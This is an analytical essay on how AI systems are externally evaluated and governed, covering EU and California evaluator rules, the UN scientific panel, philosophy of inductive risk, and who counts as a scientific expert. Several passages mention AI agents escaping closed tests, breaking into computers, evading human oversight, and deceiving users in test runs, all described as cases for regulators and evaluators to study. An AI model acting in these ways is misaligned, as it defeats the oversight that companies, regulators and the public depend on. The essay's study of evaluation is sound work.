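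California is trying to build up private examiners instead. Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* describes two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026. One sets standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ evaluators, and the other creates a registry of evaluators. Newsom also asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether the state should require evaluators to work inside the companies that develop the most powerful systems, and whether it should define an adequate audit. California has started with who is qualified to examine a system, and has left open how much examiners may require companies to show them.

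Supporters of the California and EU rules expect them to have effects well beyond both places. They argue that training a leading model is so expensive that companies will build one version to the strictest standard rather than a separate version for each jurisdiction. This is plausible for a model's design but less convincing for inspection, since a company can easily admit examiners where the law requires it and turn them away elsewhere.

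In the same month, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed an open letter supporting standards for independent evaluators. They asked leading companies to give several evaluation groups the same access as the companies' own safety staff, to let those groups decide what to publish, and to rely on evaluators who disclose and limit their conflicts of interest. The signatories included a former OpenAI whistleblower and one of the UN Panel's two chairs. The chair presumably signed as an individual, but governments that want the UN Panel to stay out of policy may not care much about that distinction.

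Nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluation of AI systems, according to the Finnish foreign ministry. This is probably the declaration that Finland and Norway led in September, which initially had 22 signatories. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that the September declaration suggested an independent supervisory body, and that Guterres welcomed its call to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems reach certain levels of capability.

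Neither the letter nor the statement binds anyone. Canada's ambassador to the UN, David Lametti, hopes mid-sized countries could combine their markets with California's to persuade the largest companies to comply. Matt O'Shaughnessy, a former US State Department official now at the Center for Democracy and Technology, thinks an international framework will be very hard to create before the United States has a domestic one. The Frontier Act, a bill before Congress, would require testing. President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" for regulating AI.

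### Do examiners see only what companies show them?

Critics of all these arrangements say that an examiner with no right of access and no power to impose sanctions will see only what the company chooses to show. Suppose one in twenty of a company's test runs contains a breach. An examiner who picks 60 runs at random has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one breach. If the company picks the runs, the examiner may see none, even if it picks 600. The UN Panel's brief on the Hugging Face incident describes about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. Whoever selects extracts from a record that large has great influence over the conclusion.

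Virkkunen conceded part of the point in November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She told journalists that companies had filed the incident reports the law requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. A duty to disclose cannot solve that problem, because companies cannot report incidents they have not noticed.

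Examiners who depend on a company's goodwill may also soften what they say. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California State Assembly, says evaluators tell her they have to be careful "because we want them to let us back in". The evaluators' contracts with the companies add to this pressure.

One reply is to put access and sanctions into law, as the EU has done. A company that gives the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine. If the company's answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model, and it may appoint members of the EU Panel to do this. The Act allows the Commission to seek access to the model, including its source code. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Edwin Weijdema, a technology executive, told Help Net Security that companies have more to fear from an order to stop using a system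 until they can prove it complies.

This answers much of the objection, but a fine for a misleading reply deters a company only if somebody can tell that the reply is misleading. Three campaign groups, one of them led by Moës, the EU Panel's vice-chair, make a similar complaint in an open letter to EU leaders. According to the summary by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, they argue that the most demanding obligations depend on what companies declare about themselves, so the EU needs to be able to check claims about matters such as computing use and test results.

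Examiners can also get information without going through the company. The AI Office runs an anonymous whistleblower channel for employees and contractors, and businesses that build products on another company's model can file complaints about it. The public also has a complaints tool, but it does not cover the duties of general-purpose model developers. The whistleblower channel is probably the most useful, because an employee may know which records the company left out.

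O'Shaughnessy doubts that compulsion will produce good examinations. He and his colleagues concluded that organisations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only to satisfy the law, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan takes the opposite view, that companies may test for show without strong legal requirements. The disagreement is partly about what an examination is for. Improving a company's safety practices requires its cooperation, but an examiner who wants to know how many models escaped needs the logs, which a strong enough law can force a reluctant company to hand over.

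The Commission also has to use the law. Before its powers took effect, researchers and civil-society groups urged it to use them with "confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Trump has already threatened the EU over its fines on American technology companies, and the AI Office's AI safety unit has only about 40 people. The Irish Times' *'You should freak out'* (2026) reports that the Commission hired outside specialists, including the evaluator METR, to help its regulators spot signs of models evading human oversight. METR has also worked with OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies the Commission is now questioning.

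## Whether expertise about AI gives scientists a larger say in what to do

An examiner can learn from a company's logs how many of its models escaped, but not whether the company should have to stop training larger ones. Some scientists believe that people who understand a danger early have a duty to campaign for a remedy. Their critics reply that knowing about a danger doesn't give anyone special authority to decide how much other people should give up to avoid it.

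### Campaigns by scientists

On 9 July 1955, the philosopher Bertrand Russell presented the press in London with a warning about the hydrogen bomb. Eleven people had signed it, most of them physicists, including Albert Einstein. In *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (Pugwash, 1955), the signatories wrote that a war with such bombs might end the human race, although none of the scientists and strategists who had given warnings would call that outcome certain. They asked people to choose between ending the human race and renouncing war. They also wrote that experts' opinions on the danger did not seem to depend on politics and that "the men who know most are the most gloomy".

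Physics alone cannot show that this danger requires this remedy. The signatories argued that a ban on hydrogen bombs would not survive the outbreak of a war, because both sides would start building bombs at once, so war itself had to end. Physicists have no special skill in predicting what governments will do. In the seven decades since, people have neither renounced war nor destroyed themselves, though luck may partly explain their survival. Two of the signatories did not dispute what the bombs could do but attached reservations about the remedy. Frédéric Joliot-Curie wanted everyone to agree to any limits on national sovereignty, and Hermann Muller wanted any disarmament to be balanced.

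The warning did lead directly to a conference of scientists in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in 1957, according to Pugwash's *London Launch of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto*. The conference grew into an organisation that kept scientists from both sides of the Cold War talking to each other. The organisation shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

Other scientists have tried to contain a danger themselves. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* describes how the physicist Leo Szilard urged his colleagues in 1939 to stop publishing on nuclear fission. Some journals eventually held papers back, and Soviet physicists took the shortage as confirmation that a bomb was possible. Szilard was one of the leading experts on fission, but that did not help him foresee how a rival would interpret the missing papers.

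In the 1970s, molecular biologists led by Paul Berg grew worried about recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different sources. They feared that harmless bacteria might acquire genes that cause cancer, or that dangerous ones might become resistant to antibiotics. In an open letter they called for a voluntary halt to the research, and many of their colleagues complied. In February 1975 a larger group, almost all of them life scientists, met at Asilomar in California and proposed rules for containing the experiments. These rules became the core of the US government's guidelines in June 1976.

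Scientists started a debate at Asilomar that other people finished, though people often cite the meeting as proof that scientists can govern themselves. On the evening the federal guidelines came out, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, held a public hearing on the research. A local review board then met in public twice a week through the autumn, listened to scientists explain their plans and hosted debates over rival safety rules. In February 1977 the city council passed an ordinance that went further than the federal guidelines and established a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections. Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry, so the stricter rules evidently did not drive the research away.

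AI scientists have drawn on these precedents. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists, began in England in October 2023. In Beijing the following March, the participants cited Cold War cooperation and proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval. In September 2025, Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN. In it, more than 200 prominent people asked governments to agree on binding limits by the end of 2026. With less than a month left, the governments that favour independent evaluation have signed only non-binding statements.

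A month after Ressa's speech, the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*, meaning AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The signatories want a ban on developing it until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. This is more modest than the demand of 1955, because scientists would judge whether development is safe, but everyone would have a say in whether to go ahead.

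Yoshua Bengio signed both calls. Within months, he and Ressa were chairing a UN panel that is not allowed to prescribe policy. Its terms don't require them to disown their earlier campaigns, but a government that dislikes the Panel's findings can cite those campaigns as a reason to dismiss them.

The Breakthrough Institute's *What Role for Experts in the Climate Debate?* raises the question of whether climate scientists who fear a disaster are obliged to campaign. They may believe that a policy follows logically from their findings, but they risk their authority when they promote it. A duty to warn is easier to defend than a duty to promote a remedy. If only a few people can see a danger, only they can warn of it. Once they have, other people can compare the remedies, and some of them will know more than the scientists about treaties, industries or the effects of a ban.

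### The argument that facts give no authority over values

In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, the American political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. describes four roles that scientists can take in politics. A *pure scientist* does research and stays out of politics, though Pielke doubts that such people exist. A *science arbiter* answers factual questions that decision-makers ask. An *issue advocate* tries to narrow the choice, often to a single policy. An *honest broker* clarifies or widens the choice, much as a travel website lists available flights without telling anyone where to go.

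Pielke considers open advocacy fundamental to a healthy democracy, but he condemns the *stealth issue advocate*, who promotes a policy while pretending only to report the science. By this standard the AI campaigners behave well, because someone who signs a call for a ban is advocating openly. Members of an assessment body are at greater risk of doing what he condemns. *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, a review of Pielke's book in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that he accuses the IPCC of stealth advocacy through the assumptions in its analysis. If the IPCC, the usual model for such bodies, is open to this charge, a promise not to prescribe policy gives limited protection against it.

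The role of honest broker might suit the UN Panel better than that of arbiter, which it has mostly played. A report that set out several policies and their likely effects, without favouring any, would partly satisfy both Uruguay, which asked for recommendations, and India, which opposed them. Pielke thinks committees do this job best, since few individuals can see an issue from every side.

He also thinks the right role depends on the problem, and contrasts an approaching tornado with national policy on abortion. People in the path of a tornado all want to survive, so a forecast of its route nearly settles what they should do. People who disagree about abortion will mostly go on disagreeing however much medicine they learn. AI resembles each in some ways. Nearly everyone wants to avoid a catastrophe, but people disagree about how likely one is, how much benefit they would give up to avoid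 it, and who should lose that benefit.

The United States has made a different argument, about which institutions may decide. Governments created the Panel by consensus in August 2025, as Spain's Foreign Ministry reported in *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025). But when the General Assembly appointed the members on 12 February 2026, the American representative, Lauren Lovelace, demanded a recorded vote. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay joining the United States in opposition and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) records her objection that the Panel and the Global Dialogue were a "significant overreach". She wanted the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. She also said AI governance was not for the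 UN "to dictate", according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026).

This objection is weak against a panel that can only publish reports, because summarising research doesn't dictate policy to anyone. It has more force against scientists who want binding international limits, since they would be asking elected governments to give up some control. But sovereignty can't settle the matter alone, because an AI agent that escapes in one country can break into a hospital's computers in another, where the patients had no vote on the first country's rules. Spain's representative made a similar point after the vote when he called for forms of governance that no state can build by itself.

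### How sure is sure enough

Scientists may not be able to avoid value judgements by reporting what is true and letting others decide what to do. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that even reporting what is true requires a value judgement. He found the usual arguments for this view weak, including the argument that scientists' values guide their choice of topics. Defenders of neutral science can reply that scientists choose a topic before the science begins.

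Rudner's own argument is about when a scientist should accept a hypothesis. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so the scientist has to decide whether it is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how confident the Manhattan Project scientists had to be that the first atomic bomb test would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had asked themselves how confident they needed to be. Philosophers now call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

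A government that is deciding whether to restrict an AI system faces the same problem, and a little arithmetic shows where the values enter. Let *p* be the probability that the system is dangerous, *a* the cost of restricting a system that turns out to be harmless, and *b* the cost of leaving a dangerous one alone. If the government restricts the system, it loses (1 − *p*)*a* on average. If it does nothing, it loses *pb* on average. Restricting is therefore better if *pb* is larger than (1 − *p*)*a*, which is the same as:

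*p* > *a*/(*a* + *b*)

If missing a danger is 19 times as bad as a needless restriction (*a* = 1, *b* = 19), the government should act at any probability of danger above 5%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it should act only above 50%. If scientists put the probability at 10%, a government that holds the first view should restrict the system and one that holds the second should leave it alone, though both accept the same science. Better research would lead them to the same decision only if it moved the estimate below 5% or above 50%.

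Scientists can at least try to estimate *p*. They can also estimate some of what goes into *a* and *b*, such as how many people an engineered disease might kill. But *a* and *b* have to be in the same unit, so somebody must weigh deaths against delayed cures, and losses in one country against gains in another. A computer scientist has no better claim to do this than anyone else affected by the result.

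Some speeches in the General Assembly were in effect about these costs. Lovelace told the other delegates that cutting-edge technologies would determine economic and strategic competition in this century, which amounts to saying that *a* is very high for the United States. Uruguay, speaking for developing countries, described what AI could do for health, education and public services. Countries that lack those services also have a lot to lose from a needless restriction, but for different reasons.

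The formula is less helpful when *b* is enormous. If *b* is human extinction, the threshold is so close to zero that almost any estimate exceeds it, so the scientists' estimate hardly matters. The argument then depends almost entirely on how people value the two mistakes, and on whether the restriction could itself do great harm, for instance by leaving the technology to a more reckless rival. So scientists who campaign against extinction rely more on values, and less on their expertise, than scientists who warn of smaller dangers. The formula also assumes that the restriction would work.

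### Leaving the decision to the user

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied to Rudner that if accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement, scientists should report probabilities instead. For example, a doctor wants to inoculate a child and a vet wants to inoculate a pet monkey from the same batch of polio vaccine. The evidence that the batch contains no live virus might be good enough for the monkey but not for the child. A scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe will serve one of them badly, and always applying the child's standard would make the vet throw away usable vaccine. If the scientist gives both of them the probability, each can apply their own threshold.

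Rudner had anticipated this move. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability has also accepted a hypothesis, that the probability is correct. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. This answer is consistent, but it does not explain what a scientist may then report, and Jeffrey counted the objection among the most serious to his view. He also admitted that science does not match his description of it, since textbooks list the laws of electromagnetism without giving their probabilities.

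Jeffrey's proposal is more practical for AI policy than this exchange suggests. The IPCC's scales of likelihood are a rough version of it, and they let governments with different thresholds use the same report. Calling a risk "serious" in an assessment means applying somebody's threshold, usually without disclosing it.

### Value judgements inside the research

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that Jeffrey's division of labour fails because scientists risk mistakes long before they have a probability to hand over. Her example is dioxin, a toxic pollutant. In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study in which they gave rats dioxin for two years and looked for tumours, and regulators came to rely on it heavily. Pathologists have examined the study's rat liver slides three times and reached different results each time. In the 1990 review, which the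 paper industry had requested, seven pathologists could not agree on how to classify the abnormalities, so they took a majority vote.

If a pathologist counts every doubtful case as harmless, dioxin looks safer and any mistake harms the public, whereas counting them all as cancer may subject industry to stricter rules than it should face. The 1990 review led the state of Maine to relax its rules. Hiding each rat's dose from the pathologist would normally keep such choices from biasing the result, but it could not here, because most of the doubtful cases came from rats on the higher doses, whose livers also showed visible signs of poisoning.

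The toxicologists also had to choose how to interpret the counts. Some assumed that dioxin was harmless below a certain dose, and others assumed that lowering the dose reduced the risk of cancer but never eliminated it. The study could not show who was right because 50 female rats at each dose were too few to detect one extra cancer in every hundred animals. Countries that assumed a safe dose allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not, such as the United States.

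People who evaluate AI systems also have to choose how to count ambiguous cases. Suppose a model clearly deceives its user in 20 out of 1,000 test runs, and in another 60 it gives a false answer that could be either deception or a mistake. An evaluator who counts only the clear cases reports a deception rate of 2%, and one who counts them all reports 8%. If the government's threshold is 5%, the evaluator's choice determines whether the model exceeds it before any official sees the result.

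In Douglas's account, values help determine how much evidence is enough, but they never count as evidence, so scientists may not believe a claim because it is convenient. Her argument does not apply to research where mistakes have no consequences outside the field. Dressel, in a paper that scrutinises the argument from inductive risk, notes that many specialists now reject value-free science either as a possibility or as an ideal.

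Her examples are strong evidence that scientists make such judgements in research, but they do not show that scientists should make them alone. The evaluator could publish both rates and explain the difference, leaving the choice to the government. This works for one or two large decisions, but a long evaluation contains hundreds of small ones, too many for any minister to review.

Lawmakers can make part of the judgement in advance, as the EU did when it let its Panel issue alerts on reasonable suspicion. A mistaken alert takes up little more than two weeks of the AI Office's attention, whereas a missed danger could do far more harm. Withdrawing a model from the market would need a higher threshold, since a mistaken withdrawal is expensive.

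### Apocalyptic language

Jacob Coxon, who has worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, claimed in early September 2026 that the people building AI think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". An engineer who had quit Google DeepMind in July suggested it might already be too late to prevent this. At an event in New York on 21 September, a journalist asked members of the UN Panel about such statements.

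Joelle Barral, a Panel member and Google DeepMind executive, answered that scientists should work out what they know and don't know, and that investing in fear was not very helpful, The Straits Times reported. Ressa complained that people talk as though AI will either kill everyone or hardly matter, and that the debate was turning into ideology. Bengio warned that if one side shouts very loudly, so can the other. He wanted a rational global discussion that included the uncertainty and the severity of the risks.

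Bengio had also given a stark warning in July, when the Panel launched its report. He told reporters that science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*. The two positions are compatible, but the July warning is closer to Coxon's than its sober tone suggests. Both men describe a terrible outcome as possible, and neither gives its probability. Russell and Einstein likewise wrote that the worst was possible and that nobody could be sure it would not happen.

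In terms of the threshold, all three warnings are about *b*. They help people who had not considered the danger, but they give a government little help in deciding whether *p* is high enough to act on. Calm language does not fix this, because an official who is told that the matter is "nuanced" still has no estimate of *p*. Whether anyone can produce a trustworthy estimate depends on how far expert surveys and forecasts can be trusted.

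The Panel's members may also underrate what alarm can achieve. Russell's dramatic launch led to decades of quiet meetings among scientists, and Berg's group got the attention of Cambridge's mayor by calling for a halt to their own research. But Russell could say that the "best authorities" unanimously agreed humanity might not survive a war with hydrogen bombs. Bengio says experts still disagree about how far to extrapolate from the evidence on AI, so a scientist who presents doom as the whole field's view overstates how far experts agree.

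### Where science ends and policy begins

So far the argument has assumed that people can tell a scientific question from a political one. Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar who studies science in public life, doubts that the boundary exists before anyone starts giving advice. Her *Expertise and Regulatory Science* argues that advisers and officials settle where science ends and policy begins while they work on the advice. *The Fifth Branch* describes scientific advisers as another branch of American government, and its cases include disputes over food preservatives, toxic waste and a pesticide used on apples.

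Jasanoff argues in an article on regulation that when scientists, officials and campaigners label a question "scientific" or "political", they are also competing over who gets to answer it. An AI company can keep the choice of a safety test with its engineers by calling that choice purely technical, and a government can give itself a reason to ignore a finding by calling it political.

Scientific advice is more than politics. Jasanoff (2013), in *Watching the Watchers*, describes it as educated guesses and reasoned judgements, which advisers can make well or badly. She asks who holds the advisers to account. Other scientists can partly do this, but they may share the advisers' assumptions.

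The UN Panel's definition of AI is a good test of her view, because few parts of a report look more neutral than a definition. The Panel describes AI systems as machine systems that, broadly speaking, "perceive, learn and act", and it adds that modern ones learn from experience in the form of data. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that no people appear in this description. He compares it with three earlier ones:

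| Source | Who sets the objectives? | How does it describe autonomy? |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, 2019 | People: objectives are "human-defined" | Systems are "designed to operate" with it |
| OECD, revised 2023 | It doesn't specify: objectives are "explicit or implicit" | Systems vary in it |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | It doesn't specify: objectives are "explicit or implicit" | Systems are "designed to operate" with it |
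| UN Panel, 2026 | It doesn't mention objectives | Systems have varying degrees of it |

Salvaggio argues that this wording directs attention to what the machine does and away from the people who built it, and that policies based on the report will also overlook those people. He blames this on Bengio's concern with AI that acts in ways its designers did not expect. He adds that warnings about the terrifying power of AI are free advertising for the companies that sell it.

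He is right that definitions spread. Two days after the report came out, the Indian news site Onmanorama (2026) used the Panel's phrase to explain AI to its readers. He is also right that the Panel made a choice, since it could have mentioned developers in half a sentence without being less accurate.

His explanation for the choice is less convincing. The OECD had dropped "human-defined" in 2023, before the Panel existed, and computer scientists have described machine learning as learning from experience for decades. Salvaggio himself quotes a passage in which the Panel traces harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment. The EU's definition also omits "human-defined", yet the AI Act imposes duties on the companies that provide AI systems, so a law can hold people responsible even if its definition of AI doesn't mention them. A warning that gives a company free advertising can also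 still be true.

The dispute does support Jasanoff. The Panel's members made a small choice of emphasis that has some bearing on whom governments hold responsible, and most readers would take the sentence containing it as plain description.

### Reports from the public

If scientists' values can affect a definition or a count of tumours, one response is to let more people look for problems. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, warned against appointing particular panels or experts to judge AI systems, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Who's in charge here?*. He argued that if only 20 organisations could evaluate models, society would miss any problems they didn't think to look for. He wants the public to be able to report faults, as software users report bugs. Governments could encourage companies to respond by freeing them from liability for any reported problem they fix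 within 60 days.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* supports part of his case. It warns that the current approach to AI risk management favours large technology companies and the mostly technical experts they employ, and it calls for a wider range of people and skills. Public reports would also help with the quantities that scientists cannot supply. For example, a patient who received a dangerous translation can describe how serious that mistake is in ways a benchmark score cannot show.

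Public reporting can't fully replace appointed examiners. People can report only what they encounter, so they would not have noticed models escaping from a closed test before the models reached anyone else's systems. Sorting through thousands of reports to find the ones that reveal a real fault also takes expertise. The 60-day rule would need care too, because a company could gain protection by fixing the symptom a user described without fixing its cause.

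Cambridge's review board suggests how scientists and decision-makers could work together. Its members needed scientists to explain what might escape from a laboratory, but they did not need the scientists' permission to ask for inspections. A city could hold such meetings twice a week with everyone in the same room. The UN gave scientists an hour when it tried to bring them together with governments, and nobody has yet tried anything like the Cambridge board for a technology whose risks cross borders.

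## Who counts as a scientist

Cambridge's review board knew which scientists to question because those scientists were asking to run the experiments. A government that wants advice on AI has to choose among software engineers, machine-learning researchers, doctors, economists and many others, and people disagree about which of them are scientists. IT specialists are the hardest to classify. They build and maintain AI systems and often understand them better than a professor does, but much of their work applies methods that other people discovered.

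An IT specialist is a scientist if their work aims to produce new knowledge that others can check and use, whatever their job title or degree. Working out why a bank's chatbot gives false answers under certain conditions, and testing the explanation, is science, but installing the chatbot is not. However, being a scientist is a poor guide to whether someone can judge an AI system.

### Official definitions

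Governments define researchers mainly to count them. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, a guide to measuring research and development, describes researchers as "professionals engaged in the conception or creation of new knowledge". Whether someone qualifies depends only on the tasks they do, so neither a doctorate nor a contract with the title "researcher" is enough. An experienced technician who left education after secondary school can count as a researcher on a project where they do a researcher's work.

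Someone who programs may or may not count as a scientist. The OECD lists software development among researchers' tasks, but "preparing computer programs" among technicians'. It counts a software project as research only if the project depends on a scientific or technological advance and aims to resolve an uncertainty systematically. Under this test, it counts new programming languages and more efficient algorithms as research, but not websites built with existing tools, routine debugging or standard security checks.

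The OECD's definition of research also excludes routine tests, even when researchers carry them out. An evaluator who runs an established benchmark on a new model is probably not doing research, though one who designs a better benchmark may be. The OECD's *AI and scientific productivity* points out that not all science is research, since many scientific workers spend their time on monitoring and testing. Regulators need people who do this work, so a panel restricted to researchers in the OECD's sense could leave out some of its most useful candidates.

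UNESCO's *Recommendation on Science and Scientific Researchers* (2018), which its member states adopted in 2017, defines scientific researchers as people "responsible for and engaged in research and development". The definition covers the social sciences and applies regardless of employer, so it includes sociologists and researchers at AI companies. Each state may add its own criteria, such as degrees or titles, so the same software engineer could count as a scientific researcher in one country but not in another. UNESCO also describes science as an enterprise that validates its results through data sharing and peer review. An engineer whose employer keeps a discovery secret fits this description badly, despite having created new knowledge.

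The International Labour Organization's (ILO) current job classification, ISCO-08, lists information and communications technology (ICT) professionals separately from science and engineering professionals. The reason was practical. The ILO's *Updating the International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO)* (2007) explains that the 1988 version was badly out of date on computing and needed more categories for it, so the separate listing is not a ruling that ICT professionals are not scientists. The draft classification in that paper also puts university teachers in a separate group for teaching professionals, so a physics professor may be in a different group from other physicists.

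The descriptions of the groups also overlap. Science and engineering professionals "conduct research", according to the Open Risk Manual's *ISCO SubMajor Group 21 Science And Engineering Professionals*, and so do ICT professionals and legal, social and cultural professionals, according to the WHO's published version of ISCO-08. None of these organisations was trying to decide whose judgement a government should trust.

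### How the two panels chose their members

According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the UN assessed candidates for the panel on "outstanding expertise in AI and related fields". It did not ask whether they were scientists. An open call in autumn 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, about 65 for each of the 40 seats. The Secretary-General's list also had to balance disciplines, regions, men and women, and richer and poorer countries, with no more than two members of any nationality. Governments' nominations received "due consideration".

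The United Nations' *Panel Members* page has a short biography of each of the 40 members. One way to sort them is by the discipline of their professorship, doctorate or stated research, or by their job if the biography gives no discipline. By this method, 32 work in computing and AI and two are physicists. The other six are a journalist (Maria Ressa), a philosopher (Mark Coeckelbergh), a physician (Bilal Mateen), a scholar of children's rights (Sonia Livingstone), an economist (Leslie Teo) and a specialist in AI governance (Andrei Neznamov).

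Some of these choices are debatable. Teo now leads the development of a large language model, and the biographies of two people in the computing group describe them as AI experts without naming a discipline. Classifying such people differently would change the total by two or three. Members of the computing group also study subjects as different as algorithms, data visualisation and linguistics. Only two biographies mention AI safety or alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue human interests), but the biographies are too short to show everything a member knows.

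The member most like an IT specialist is Jian Wang, the founder and architect of Alibaba Cloud, who now directs a laboratory. So the UN accepts people known for building systems, but no member's biography describes someone who mainly keeps them running.

The EU's legal test for expertise is broader than the one it applied in practice. The European Commission's regulation requires "scientific, technical, or sociotechnical expertise", where *sociotechnical* refers to how technology and people affect each other. It also mentions applied sectors, fundamental rights and equality. Because of the word "or", an excellent engineer with no scientific record would qualify. But the call for applications required a PhD or equivalent experience, according to the European Commission, and candidates also had to show a proven scientific impact on AI research or the study of AI's effects, according to the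 Maltese authority MDIA. A security engineer with 20 years' experience but no publications might meet the experience requirement and fail the one for scientific impact.

The European Commission (2025) also wanted one to three members from each EU country, as long as qualified candidates applied and the Panel still covered the necessary subjects. All 27 countries have at least one member. Candidates could also submit a statement from a public authority vouching for their expertise, which gave governments a small part in deciding who was an expert.

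The European Commission calls the 60 people it chose "leading technical experts". Its partial list of their fields includes capability evaluation, cyber offence and the measurement of computing power, but not rights or equality.

### Boundary work

The sociologist Thomas Gieryn argued in a 1983 article that scientists describe science differently depending on whom they want to distinguish themselves from. He called this *boundary work*. One of his examples is John Tyndall, a physicist who gave popular lectures in Victorian London. Tyndall presented science as practical and based on observation when he compared it with religion, but as theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake when he compared it with the work of engineers and mechanics, who were claiming credit for industrial progress.

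Gieryn thought people drew boundaries around science to extend their authority into new areas, to exclude rivals, or to keep outsiders from controlling their work. Similar motives exist in AI. A machine-learning researcher may call the field a science when panel seats are available, but engineering when asked for a theory of why the models work. A company may insist that only its own engineers understand a model well enough to evaluate it. Jasanoff's argument about the labels "scientific" and "political" builds on Gieryn's.

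Scientists can be right to exclude a group even when they benefit from doing so. Gieryn also describes how anatomists in nineteenth-century Edinburgh kept out phrenologists, who claimed to read character from the shape of the skull. The anatomists had positions to protect, but they were also right about phrenology. Gieryn's work therefore gives governments a reason to ask who benefits from a definition of "scientist", but not a way to choose the definition.

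### Contributory and interactional expertise

The British sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans think it is more useful to ask what people can do and how they learned it. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), they distinguish two kinds of specialist knowledge. People with *contributory expertise* can do the work of a field and add to it. People with *interactional expertise* have learned the field's language by spending a long time with its practitioners. They can follow a technical argument and ask good questions but cannot do the work themselves.

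Collins, a sociologist who had spent decades studying gravitational-wave physicists, tested the second idea on himself. He and a gravitational-wave physicist each answered seven technical questions in writing, and nine researchers in the field tried to tell which answers came from the physicist. Seven could not decide, and the other two chose Collins. A test with one sociologist and nine judges can't establish much, but the result suggests that a journalist or philosopher could learn to participate fully in a technical panel's discussions. It also suggests a problem with selecting experts by interview, because a candidate who talks like a practitioner may not be one.

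Collins and Evans also argue that people can have contributory expertise without scientific credentials. They cite the sheep farmers of Cumbria, in northern England, where radioactive fallout landed after the 1986 Chernobyl accident. Government scientists misjudged how long the contamination would last and paid little attention to what the farmers knew about local grazing. Many IT specialists likewise know how systems behave in daily use but are not called scientists.

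### What four specialists can judge

Suppose a hospital is considering an AI system that looks for cancer in chest scans, and asks four people for advice.

| Specialist | Can judge from experience | Would need help with |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineer | Whether the system is secure, keeps usable logs and still works after an update | Whether a shadow is cancer |
| Machine-learning researcher | Whether the test scans were also in the training data, and how far to trust the error rate | Which errors would harm patients most |
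| Doctor who reads scans | Whether a particular reading is right, and how serious a mistake would be | How often the system fails on scans she has not seen |
| Sociologist | Whether staff trust the system too readily, and which patients are missing from the data | Whether the code or a reading is correct |

The doctor and the engineer would not usually count as researchers under the OECD's definition while doing this, but the hospital could hardly manage without them. If a new scanner saved its images in a slightly different format, the system might start to miss cancers. The researcher's estimate of the system's error rate would no longer apply, the doctor would notice strange readings, and the engineer would probably find the cause. By then, the sociologist might have learned that the night staff had stopped checking the system's work.

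All four have some expertise relevant to the system, but none could certify it alone. They also need enough interactional expertise to understand one another. For example, a doctor who has never heard of training data would not think to ask whether it included the test scans.

### How a layperson can choose between experts

If the engineer calls the system unsafe and the researcher disagrees, the hospital's director has to decide whom to believe. The philosopher Alvin Goldman addressed this problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), partly in reply to Hardwig. He describes five kinds of evidence a layperson can use.

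The director can listen to the two experts argue. Even if she doesn't understand their premises, she can notice if one answers every objection and the other changes the subject. Goldman accepts that this is risky, because a quick and confident speaker may just be good at debating.

The director can ask what other experts think. Their number matters less than whether they reached their views separately. Suppose each expert is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and the director starts with no opinion. One expert's answer should make her 70% confident. Three experts who investigate separately and agree should make her about 93% confident, since 0.7³/(0.7³ + 0.3³) ≈ 0.93. If two of them always repeat what the third thinks, she should stay at 70%. For the same reason, agreement among 32 UN Panel members with broadly similar training is weaker evidence than agreement among 32 people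 who worked on the question separately.

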